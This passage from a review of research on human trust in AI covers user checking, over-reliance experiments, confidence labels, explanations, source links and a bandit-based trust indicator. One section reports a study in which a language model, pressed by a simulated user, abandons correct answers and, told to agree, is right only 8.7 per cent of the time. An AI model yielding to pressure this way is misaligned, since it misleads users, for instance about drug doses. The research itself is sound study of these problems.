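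Bashir and colleagues conclude that users should never trust AI completely. Yet in the stable safe outcome of their model, every user adopts AI without checking it, because the penalty alone is enough to make developers build safe systems. This result supports the institutional view at least as much as the view that users should check AI. The model applies the penalty even when no user has checked, which requires a regulator that finds unsafe systems by other means. User checks matter most when penalties are too weak, as in the table.

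In another simulation, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error, again with a penalty of 0.1. Some users kept trusting with occasional checks even when a check cost 1, and this discouraged developers from becoming unsafe. At a cost of 2, no users kept doing this, and safe development collapsed. When Bashir and colleagues made them experiment more often, 56 per cent of developers remained safe even at that cost. A varied population seems to help, because a minority of users who check can protect everyone else.

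The model probably understates the value of occasional checks. Its developers never change their behaviour during the ten rounds, so the first check always exposes an unsafe developer and later checks reveal nothing new, whereas real developers update their products. If an update made the dose assistant unsafe, a user who checked a quarter of its answers would take four uses on average to discover the problem, even if one check were enough to reveal it. This user's trust passes the causal test, but with a delay during which wrong doses could do harm.

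### Choosing what to check

Ferrario illustrates the problem with excessive checking through the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to look for Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Bob repeatedly consults the system's documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build a special interface. His colleagues rely on the same system just as appropriately with far less effort. Similarly, a patient who looked up every dose in a reference book would gain little from asking an AI assistant first.

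Selective checking can keep much of the benefit. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the assistant got 3 of 60 answers about common medicines wrong and 18 of 40 about unusual combinations. Suppose a pharmacist needs five minutes to check an answer and catches every error.

| Answers checked | Time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 40 chosen at random | 200 minutes | About 8 | About 13 |
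| The 40 on unusual combinations | 200 minutes | 18 | 3 |
| All 100 | 500 minutes | 21 | 0 |

Checking the unusual combinations takes about 11 minutes for each error caught. Checking the common medicines takes 100 minutes for each error, but may still be worthwhile if a mistake could kill someone. To check selectively, users need to know where the system tends to fail and how much harm each kind of error would do. They also need a check that doesn't repeat the system's mistakes. A second assistant trained on the same faulty data might repeat them.

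People who check selectively still need trust with good resolution, because they trust the answers they leave unchecked. They should also check a few of those answers at random, in case the system gets worse. Suppose an update raises the assistant's error rate on common medicines from 5 to 20 per cent. A user who checks six answers has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one error before the update and a 74 per cent chance after it, so finding a single error would be weak evidence that the system had got worse. If 1,000 users each checked six answers and pooled the results, they would find about 300 errors before the update and 1,200 after it. Somebody would have to collect and publish those results. A hospital or regulator could also pay for the checks, so that they did not depend on users who would rather leave the work to others.

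Users have no way to check some AI answers. Ferrario observes that doctors usually cannot tell whether an AI's prediction is correct when they have to act on it, since they would not need the AI if they could. Scientists face a similar problem with one another's work. As Koskinen (2023) explains in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, philosophers widely accept that researchers who cannot examine their colleagues' contributions have to trust those colleagues, and that such trust is possible only between people who are accountable for what they do. An opaque AI tool is not accountable, and its users cannot follow how it works. If Ryan is also right that nobody can trust such a tool, its users can only rely on it and look for accountable people who have tested it.

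People may also find it hard to follow advice to trust less. Levy's *In trust we trust* discusses two betrayals of trust in academic life, a set of hoax submissions to journals and a false identity on social media. Levy argues that people should not become less trusting in such settings, because knowledge depends on trust, and that they cannot reduce their trust at will. If people cannot reduce their trust in AI at will either, rules may work better than warnings. A ward could require a second person to check every child's dose against a reference book, however much the nurses trust the assistant. The nurses would then be trusting the book's editors, which is reasonable if the editors have tested their figures and must answer for mistakes.

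## Whether people's trust follows how reliable a system is

The four positions make different assumptions about how people come to trust AI. If users' trust rose and fell with a system's reliability, they would have little need for certifiers or warnings. Otherwise, their trust is a poor guide to whether a system deserves it. The evidence comes from experiments that control the quality of an AI's answers, and from surveys that examine how attitudes toward AI relate to trust in governments and other people.

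### Attitudes and actions

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with experiments, and neither method is straightforward. Everett and colleagues point out that many questionnaires include questions about both whether people trust an AI and whether they think it is reliable, so a single score mixes their willingness to depend on the system with their opinion of its performance.

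Experiments can be just as hard to interpret. In a "trust game", a player sends money to a partner, who decides how much to return. Some researchers use an AI as the partner, but an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is unclear what the amount sent measures. Other researchers measure trust by how far people change their judgements after hearing an AI's advice, but much of the literature calls this persuasion.

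The two kinds of measure can also give conflicting results, as they did for AI moral advisers. Some people show the opposite mismatch, saying they trust a system but not using it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high.

Even an exact record of what someone did can leave it unclear whether they relied on the AI. If a nurse and the dose assistant both arrive at five millilitres, the nurse may have followed the assistant or worked out the dose alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, makes this criticism of studies that only count how often people agree with an AI. Twenty of the 22 experiments had more than one step, typically asking people to answer, showing them the AI's advice and letting them answer again. This shows who changed their mind, but few people consult an AI that way in ordinary life.

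### When the AI is wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people who can ask an AI still admit that they do not know, which earlier experiments had not measured. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer.

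Some participants could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got nearly all of these questions wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues had chosen the questions for this reason. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so a model trained on it tends to invent them.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. Blank and meaningless replies counted as declining, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recordings of its wrong answers instead. This time, people declined 44 per cent of the questions without the AI's answers and 3 per cent when they could consult them.

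The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers now do in many search engines.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
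|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Repeat with no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Repeat with reminders of the money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people with access to the AI gave about a third as many correct answers as people without it. The AI must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right, because if it had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have given at least as many correct answers as people without it.

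Having the AI also made people more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rating when no money was at stake was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Part of this gap could come from people who declined to answer, who presumably reported little confidence. But even if all of them had reported zero, the people who did answer without the AI would have averaged only about 36.

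Money helped a little, reducing the number of questions on which participants asked for advice, when they could request it, from about 5.4 out of six to 4.9, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the repeat. They also gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to make people decline when the AI was available, but found no sign of this. Where money made people more willing to decline, the increase was similar with and without the AI.

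Based on the averages for automatic advice, a participant would lose about 4 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 39 cents with it. A participant who declined every question would lose nothing.

These payments also give some evidence of what people believed. When no money was at stake, a wrong answer was no worse than a blank, so even someone who trusted the AI very little could sensibly copy its answer. With 10 cents to gain or lose, copying made sense only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong, and many participants behaved as though they thought it was.

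The experiments cannot show whether trust follows reliability, because the AI was almost always wrong. Testing this would require comparing people's reliance on better and worse systems. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people's tendency to decline questions falls as much when the AI is usually right. If it were right nine times in ten, answering every question might be the best policy. Participants may reasonably have expected such accuracy from their everyday use of AI, and nothing in the procedure showed them that the model kept making mistakes.

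The results also don't measure how often current models are wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. It is also unclear whether trust explains the behaviour. Having a ready answer may have made committing to one seem easier, or the answer's fluency may have kept people from stopping to think.

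### When the AI is sometimes right

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants were given seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind, and could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short, confident explanation in both cases.

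In the first study, 121 people worked alone and solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Another 238 could consult the chatbot, and they solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it for only about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool to help with one's own reasoning, as people do with a calculator. The experiment recorded only people's answers, so it cannot show how much scrutiny each person gave. Still, people working alone could solve nearly half of the puzzles, while those who consulted the chatbot rejected only a fifth of its wrong answers. Some of this difference may arise because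 people opened the chatbot for the puzzles they found hardest.

A simple measure of the resolution of people's reliance is how much more often they follow right answers than wrong ones. This gap would be 100 percentage points for someone who could always tell the two apart and zero for someone who never could. Shaw and Nave's later studies, with 485 and 450 participants, tested whether a time limit or a reward would change the gap.

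| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second study, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second study, 30 seconds a puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third study, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The negative gap under time pressure may be chance, because Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selective people were. Participants in the last row earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected twice as many wrong answers as before but also accepted slightly more right ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.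 Since everyone in this group received both the reward and the feedback, the study cannot show which helped.

Even a large gap between how often people agreed with the chatbot's right answers and its wrong ones doesn't prove that they were judging the chatbot. Someone who ignored the chatbot and solved every puzzle correctly would agree with all its right answers and none of its wrong ones. The reward probably led some people to work harder on the puzzles, which would widen the gap without changing their opinion of the chatbot.

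In the first study, people with the chatbot were more confident than people without it (77 against 65 per cent), and their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers. UC Irvine (2025) reports experiments that found a mismatch between how reliable people think language models are and how reliable they are. It suggests that one reason is that answers from language models do not automatically include a level of certainty, so a wrong answer can sound as certain as a right one.

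In the first study, the chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, compared with 46 per cent for those without, so consulting it was not necessarily foolish. If people had used it in the same way however often it was right, access would have raised their scores as long as it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the puzzles. In an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw says that using AI is not in itself irrational and that controlled puzzles do not fully show how people use it elsewhere.

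In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. Questionnaires therefore help predict who will rely on AI too much. But participants filled in this one after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have raised their stated trust. A third factor, such as familiarity with chatbots, could also have raised both trust and reliance.

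### Whether experience changes trust

In Shaw and Nave's studies, each person saw both right and wrong answers. To learn whether trust follows a system's overall reliability, researchers need to give different people systems of different quality, much as Jacovi and Miller proposed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports a preregistered experiment that comes close to this design.

In October 2025, 418 adults in Britain judged an AI that examines photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. Each saw 15 cases with a cancer score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. The cases came from one of five sets, which differed in the quality of the AI's predictions. Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. Those who best estimated the AI's accuracy earned a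 bonus.

The experiment also varied the introduction. One group saw no example predictions from the AI. Other groups saw high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

Compared with the group that saw no examples, only this last warning made a reliable difference, and only to the ratings of individual cases. It did not reliably change scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI once the analysis allowed for differences between participants. Whether people had seen confident or unsure examples did not seem to matter.

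The quality of the predictions had a modest effect at most. The set of cases people saw accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation in their case-by-case trust and 0.2 per cent of the variation in their questionnaire answers. Some of the 6.4 per cent may reflect other differences between the sets, such as how decisive the scores looked.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* also reports that the set of cases explains a much larger share, about 31 per cent, of the variation in the distance between people's trust and the AI's measured performance, and takes this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality. That seems too generous. If everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, people whose AI was right 70 per cent of the time would be at a distance of zero, and people whose AI was right 50 per cent of the time would be at a distance of 20. The set of cases would then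 explain all the variation in distance, although nobody's trust had responded to the AI's performance.

Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants never learned which predictions were correct. They had only the displayed scores, the maps, the photographs and a short lesson on the signs of skin cancer. A patient using the dose assistant is in a similar position when nobody checks the doses. The experiment suggests that people learn little from exposure without feedback. It did not test what they would learn with feedback, or whether participants would have acted on their ratings.

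People respond to mistakes they can see. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly when an algorithm performs badly, especially on tasks that people consider easy. But the mistakes people notice can mislead them about how reliable a system is. A dosing assistant that misspelled common drug names might lose more trust than one that spelled everything correctly but got some children's doses wrong.

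People's trust also depends on things other than performance. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send emails and change files, for five everyday tasks. Trust was lowest, at 3.1 out of 5, when the agent wrote to a professor, and students strongly wanted it to ask before sending. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not draw the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted to actions that were both impossible to undo and visible to other people. Some students regretted handing over a task even when they rated the result a success.

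This is sensible caution, but it shows trust varying with the consequences of an action rather than with how often the agent gets it right. Mayer and colleagues would describe some of that variation as a change in perceived risk. A single question about trust after each task cannot separate trust from perceived risk.

### Where default trust comes from

Since people's trust depends so little on a system's performance, it must depend partly on other things. In the skin-cancer experiment, one of the most consistent predictors of people's ratings was their general tendency to trust AI, which they had reported before hearing about the system. Surveys have examined whether trust in AI also depends on people's attitudes to governments, science and each other.

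In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents rated DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT, an American one, on scales from 1 to 5 for competence and reliability and for emotional trust, such as willingness to share feelings with the model. They also rated their trust in the government, particularly in its handling of AI.

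DeepSeek scored slightly higher on competence (3.58 versus 3.50) and clearly higher on emotional trust (3.44 versus 3.18). Its advantage depended on how much people trusted the government. In the table, "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Kind of trust | DeepSeek, low trust in government | ChatGPT, low trust in government | DeepSeek, high trust in government | ChatGPT, high trust in government |
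|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Emotional | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

This pattern may only partly reflect trust transfer, in which confidence in the state carries over to a product of the country it governs. People who trusted the government more also trusted ChatGPT more, although the Chinese government does not back ChatGPT. Some people may trust most things, or tend to agree with survey questions. People with high trust in government rated DeepSeek's competence 0.45 points higher than people with low trust did, and ChatGPT's 0.24 points higher, so perhaps only the remaining 0.21 points are evidence of transfer.

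Even that remainder may have another cause. National pride could raise trust in both the government and DeepSeek, or people who found DeepSeek useful could have become more impressed by the government's AI policy. Huang and colleagues surveyed their respondents, who were mostly young and mostly students, only once, so they cannot tell whether trust in the government or in DeepSeek came first. They also cannot tell whose trust was appropriate, because they did not measure how well either model did the respondents' tasks.

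A much larger survey found a less clear relationship. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Of those who gave an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57 per cent said good.

The best predictor of a favourable answer was a belief that science and technology make the world better. It was among the leading predictors in every national sample, although its effect was not huge. Given one person with a favourable view and one with an unfavourable view, Flanders and Nungsari's full statistical model would pick out the favourable one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent without the question about science.

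The relationship between trust in institutions and views of AI varied. Confidence in social media was associated with favourable views. Having more confidence in government than one's compatriots could be associated with unfavourable views, once people's other answers were controlled for. Among some groups of respondents, however, believing that institutions are competent and honest was associated with favourable views.

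Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways such a mixture could arise. People may welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it, or because they distrust the people and institutions it might replace. The survey had no question about whether respondents wanted AI to replace a particular institution, so its results cannot distinguish between these reasons. It also measured opinions about AI's effect on humanity, which people can hold without using or trusting any AI system.

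In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whether they would choose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide in each of 30 situations. Students chose adults most often (35 per cent), followed by AI (28 per cent). They preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

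This evidence does not justify the word "emerges" in the title, because Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas did not alter anyone's trust in people to see whether trust in AI would change. Students also chose from a fixed set of options, so those who distrusted adults and priests had to pick something else. They would choose AI more often even if they trusted it no more than other students did.

Transfer and compensation could both occur, because transfer depends on trust in whoever offers the AI and compensation on distrust of whoever it replaces. One patient may trust the dose assistant because the hospital offers it, while another uses a chatbot at home because of a bad experience with doctors. Researchers could test for either cause by showing people identical answers, randomly varying which organisation appears to offer them, and seeing whether trust changes. Varying the accuracy of the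 answers as well would show whether a respected name makes people less responsive to mistakes.

### Wary opinions and heavy use

Opinion polls seem to contradict the experiments. More Americans say they are concerned about AI than enthusiastic about it, yet the Americans recruited for most of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments consulted the AI on most questions when they could.

The polls and the experiments measure different things. Someone can fear for jobs or human survival and still expect a chatbot to correctly name the colour of a cartoon turtle. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in an AI's performance from trust in its morality, and note that people strongly disapprove of autonomous weapons even though such weapons might be more efficient than soldiers. Scharowski and colleagues' finding that trust and distrust behave like separate qualities also fits this.

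People's alternatives also matter. Participants without the AI got little more than a quarter of the film questions right. If one of them thought the AI had an even chance of being right, they would have low trust in it but good reason to prefer its answer to their own guess. Doubting an AI is also much easier than checking its answers. And many search engines and workplace programs now show AI answers unasked, so people may have no practical way to avoid them.

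Finally, a national poll includes people who seldom use AI. In Shaw and Nave's second study, participants who used the chatbot at most once scored 3.45 on the trust questionnaire, and those who used it more often scored 4.44. Wary participants did rely on the chatbot less, so their attitudes matched their behavior. But a poll cannot show how much people who do use AI rely on it, or whether they rely on it when it is right.

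### What this means for the four positions

The experiments show that people's trust is far from matching reliability, which some consider the ideal. Participants followed right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference was small until they received rewards and feedback. The improvement suggests that people can become more selective when they learn their results quickly. They may get quick feedback on puzzles and routine calculations, where someone can reveal the right answer, but a patient deciding on a dose seldom does.

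There is evidence for the institutional view's claim that ordinary users cannot judge AI systems well by themselves, but the evidence that they can safely trust institutions instead is much weaker. Huang and colleagues' survey is consistent with people extending trust from a government to a product, but it does not show that this trust would fall if the government stopped supervising AI. Even if people do extend trust in this way, they could do so just as easily with a careless regulator as with a careful one.

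Sceptics about trust mediators can point to the same gap between trust and reliability, since people who trust a familiar name may keep trusting it after the quality behind it declines. However, the sceptics' argument is about the conduct of platforms, certifiers and regulators. These studies examine users' trust and do not test whether anyone can establish that a mediator is trustworthy.

Participants often accepted wrong answers even when they stood to lose money, so people who favour checking have good reason to worry. But the polls suggest that many people are already wary of AI, and this does not seem to have made them check much. Advice to distrust AI may therefore change what people say more than what they do, which is another reason to prefer mandatory checks to warnings.

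## Whether signals given during use help people trust the right answers

People often follow an AI's wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones, partly because the two look alike on the screen. Designers have tried to make them look different by displaying the system's confidence, statements such as "I don't know", explanations of its reasoning, and links to sources. If these signals worked, users could adjust their trust for each answer without first needing long experience with the system.

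A useful signal has to make people less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones. If an assistant that recommends drug doses put a red warning beside every answer, patients would probably take fewer wrong doses but also fewer right ones. A signal that makes people more selective, rather than just warier, widens the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept.

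### Stated confidence

A confidence score should help users decide which answers to check. If the dose assistant is right nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence and half the time when it reports 50 per cent, a patient could accept the 90 per cent answers and ring a pharmacist about the others. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which showing an AI's confidence improved people's calibration but not their performance.

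In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave five times the usual starting dose. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage or a phrase, regardless of whether the answer was right.

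People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The confidence labels therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answers were right, and both effects were small. The experiment shows that people pay some attention to confidence labels, but it cannot show whether accurate labels would help them, because the labels it used were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

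People also disagree about what confidence figures mean. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, people variously took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, and how closely it matched its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. A patient who takes "85 per cent" to mean this has less reason to check the answer than one who expects about one answer in seven to be wrong.

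In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty estimates. The other groups saw the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or coloured highlighting on uncertain words.

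| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

No display reliably helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Highlighted words led them to accept about six more answers in every hundred, whether right or wrong. The single score may have increased both overtrust and undertrust, but the difference could be due to chance. Scores for each step made people check less. They opened links on about 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group without scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the clear layout let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. That would be a benefit if the scores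 were good, but language models are often overconfident when wrong, and the participants' accuracy did not improve.

Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which such explanations did not change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

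The most hopeful result comes from an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), which told people after every answer whether the AI had been right. Each of the 200 participants completed 50 trials, in which they watched moving dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The experiment set the score too high for some people and too low for others, and reversed it for one group, so that the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence.

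People with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and 87 per cent in the last ten. By then they believed 92 per cent of its right answers and 19 per cent of its wrong ones. People with an underconfident AI improved about as much. The reversed signal was harder to learn, and 44 per cent of that group failed to learn it.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that a person infers from it, then

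log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the person's surprise at the result. With the study's average starting values, a newcomer would take 10 per cent confidence from the AI to mean about a 29 per cent chance that it is right, and 90 per cent confidence to mean about an 89 per cent chance.

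A confidence score can therefore be useful even when it is too high or too low, provided it is consistently higher for right answers than for wrong ones and people get feedback. But the signal in this experiment was unusually informative, because a perfect observer could have correctly judged whether the AI was right in 97 per cent of cases. Patients seldom learn whether a dose was right, and a new version of the model could make whatever they had learned outdated.

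Designers might instead change the displayed number to suit how people read it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusts a model's calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort probabilities, and reports better decisions. But the adjusted number would mislead users who understood probabilities correctly.

Users also have to judge their own knowledge. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that, on visual puzzles, people adopted the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36 per cent when they were most sure. This is sensible only if their confidence matches their ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

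### Admissions of ignorance and error

An assistant that says it does not know gives the user a reason to look elsewhere, but the wording seems to matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

Warren and colleagues added a sentence advising users to double-check the answer. Across all their confidence displays, low confidence made both right and wrong answers seem less accurate. An assistant that hedges too often would therefore cause some undertrust.

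Showing low confidence might protect trust later. When participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell by 0.57 points on average if they had seen high confidence and 0.41 if they had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident mistakes more harshly. But high confidence had also improved people's initial impressions, so some of the larger fall may only have reversed that improvement.

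Admissions of error are less informative when users ask for them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for an incorrect or alternative answer. Without added instructions, the model ended with the right answer 59.6 per cent of the time. Instructing it to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9 per cent, and instructing it to agree with the user lowered it to 8.7 per cent.

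If a patient objects to a correct dose, the assistant may thus apologize and give a wrong one. The apology is better evidence of a mistake if the patient gave the assistant a new fact, such as a kidney condition, than if the patient merely insisted.

### Explanations

An explanation should let users compare the system's reasoning with what they already know. Jacovi and Miller's intrinsic trust develops this way, but the comparison helps users trust the right answers only if the explanations for wrong answers look worse.

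*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources together. In the study, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw right and wrong AI answers, which came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that half of the AI's answers are right.

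| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without any help, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Explanations reduced undertrust of right answers but increased overtrust of wrong ones. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when the AI was wrong.

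Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers helped by accident, because the AI contradicted itself. For example, it answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. A reader who knows nothing about Brazil can still notice the contradiction, so contradictions are especially useful to people who lack expertise, but they don't help when a wrong answer and its explanation agree.

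Explanations may also help more when they point to something the user can see. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 per cent. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. A dose assistant's explanation might repeat the child's weight and show the multiplication, so that a parent could spot a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

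Undertrust can also persist despite a good explanation. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people kept rejecting correct predictions even though the models had explained them.

### Sources to check

Links give users evidence from outside the system. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, they were the only addition that led people both to accept more right answers (six more in a hundred) and to accept fewer wrong ones (ten fewer in a hundred). Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement on wrong answers.

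People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where links appeared. Some of those who did found that the source contradicted the AI, and 45 participants wrote that this made them change their answer. Others treated the mere presence of links as a sign of quality.

People may open even fewer references outside experiments designed around checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that ChatGPT's users were the most active, opening about 12 per cent of references and hovering the cursor over 22 per cent. Most satisfaction scores were above 4, even for systems with less accurate references.

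The quality of the sources also matters. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so a person who clicked had a good chance of finding the truth. An assistant may instead link to a page that does not support its answer, and users who never click cannot tell that link from a good one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when their support is weak.

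The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to see the relevant passage beside the claim, which would save effort. A hospital could go further by having the assistant display the line from the official drug guide that gives the dose, so the nurse could compare the two doses in a few seconds.

### An indicator that learns whom to trust

Henrique and Santos propose a separate program that advises people, before each decision, whether to trust an opinion. It uses contextual bandits, a family of learning algorithms that try different options with unknown results while favouring those that have worked well. These algorithms also use clues about which option is likely to work this time.

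For each case, the program receives the known facts, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the decision they are about to make. It estimates which answer would earn the highest reward, then marks an opinion as trustworthy if it matches that answer and untrustworthy if it doesn't. Once the result is known, the program updates its estimates. If it were used with an AI that recommends drug doses, it might learn that pharmacists often correct the doses for small children and start marking those doses as untrustworthy.

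Henrique and Santos tried three algorithms. One of them, LinUCB, predicts the reward for each possible answer from a weighted sum of the facts and opinions. It then adds a bonus, which is larger when there have been few similar cases, and picks the answer with the highest total. The bonus makes it try answers for which it has little data. The other two use a decision tree and a small neural network.

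They score calibration by the distance *T* = |*G* − *g*|, where *G* is the reward from making the best decision every time and *g* is the reward the team earned. In one dataset, people with AI advice predicted whether someone would want a second date. They were right 1,537 times in 2,400, so *T* was 863. With the choices made by the algorithm LinUCB, *T* would have been about 137.

This score measures the quality of decisions, and trust is inferred from them. A team loses points even for a mistake nobody could have foreseen. The table gives rewards as a percentage of the maximum for three sets of recorded decisions.

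| Decisions | AI alone | Person with AI | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second dates (one of several groups) | 70% | 64% | 94% (LinUCB) | 40% (tree) |
| Whether released defendants would break their terms (one of three groups) | 60% | 58% | 68% (tree) | 50% (network) |
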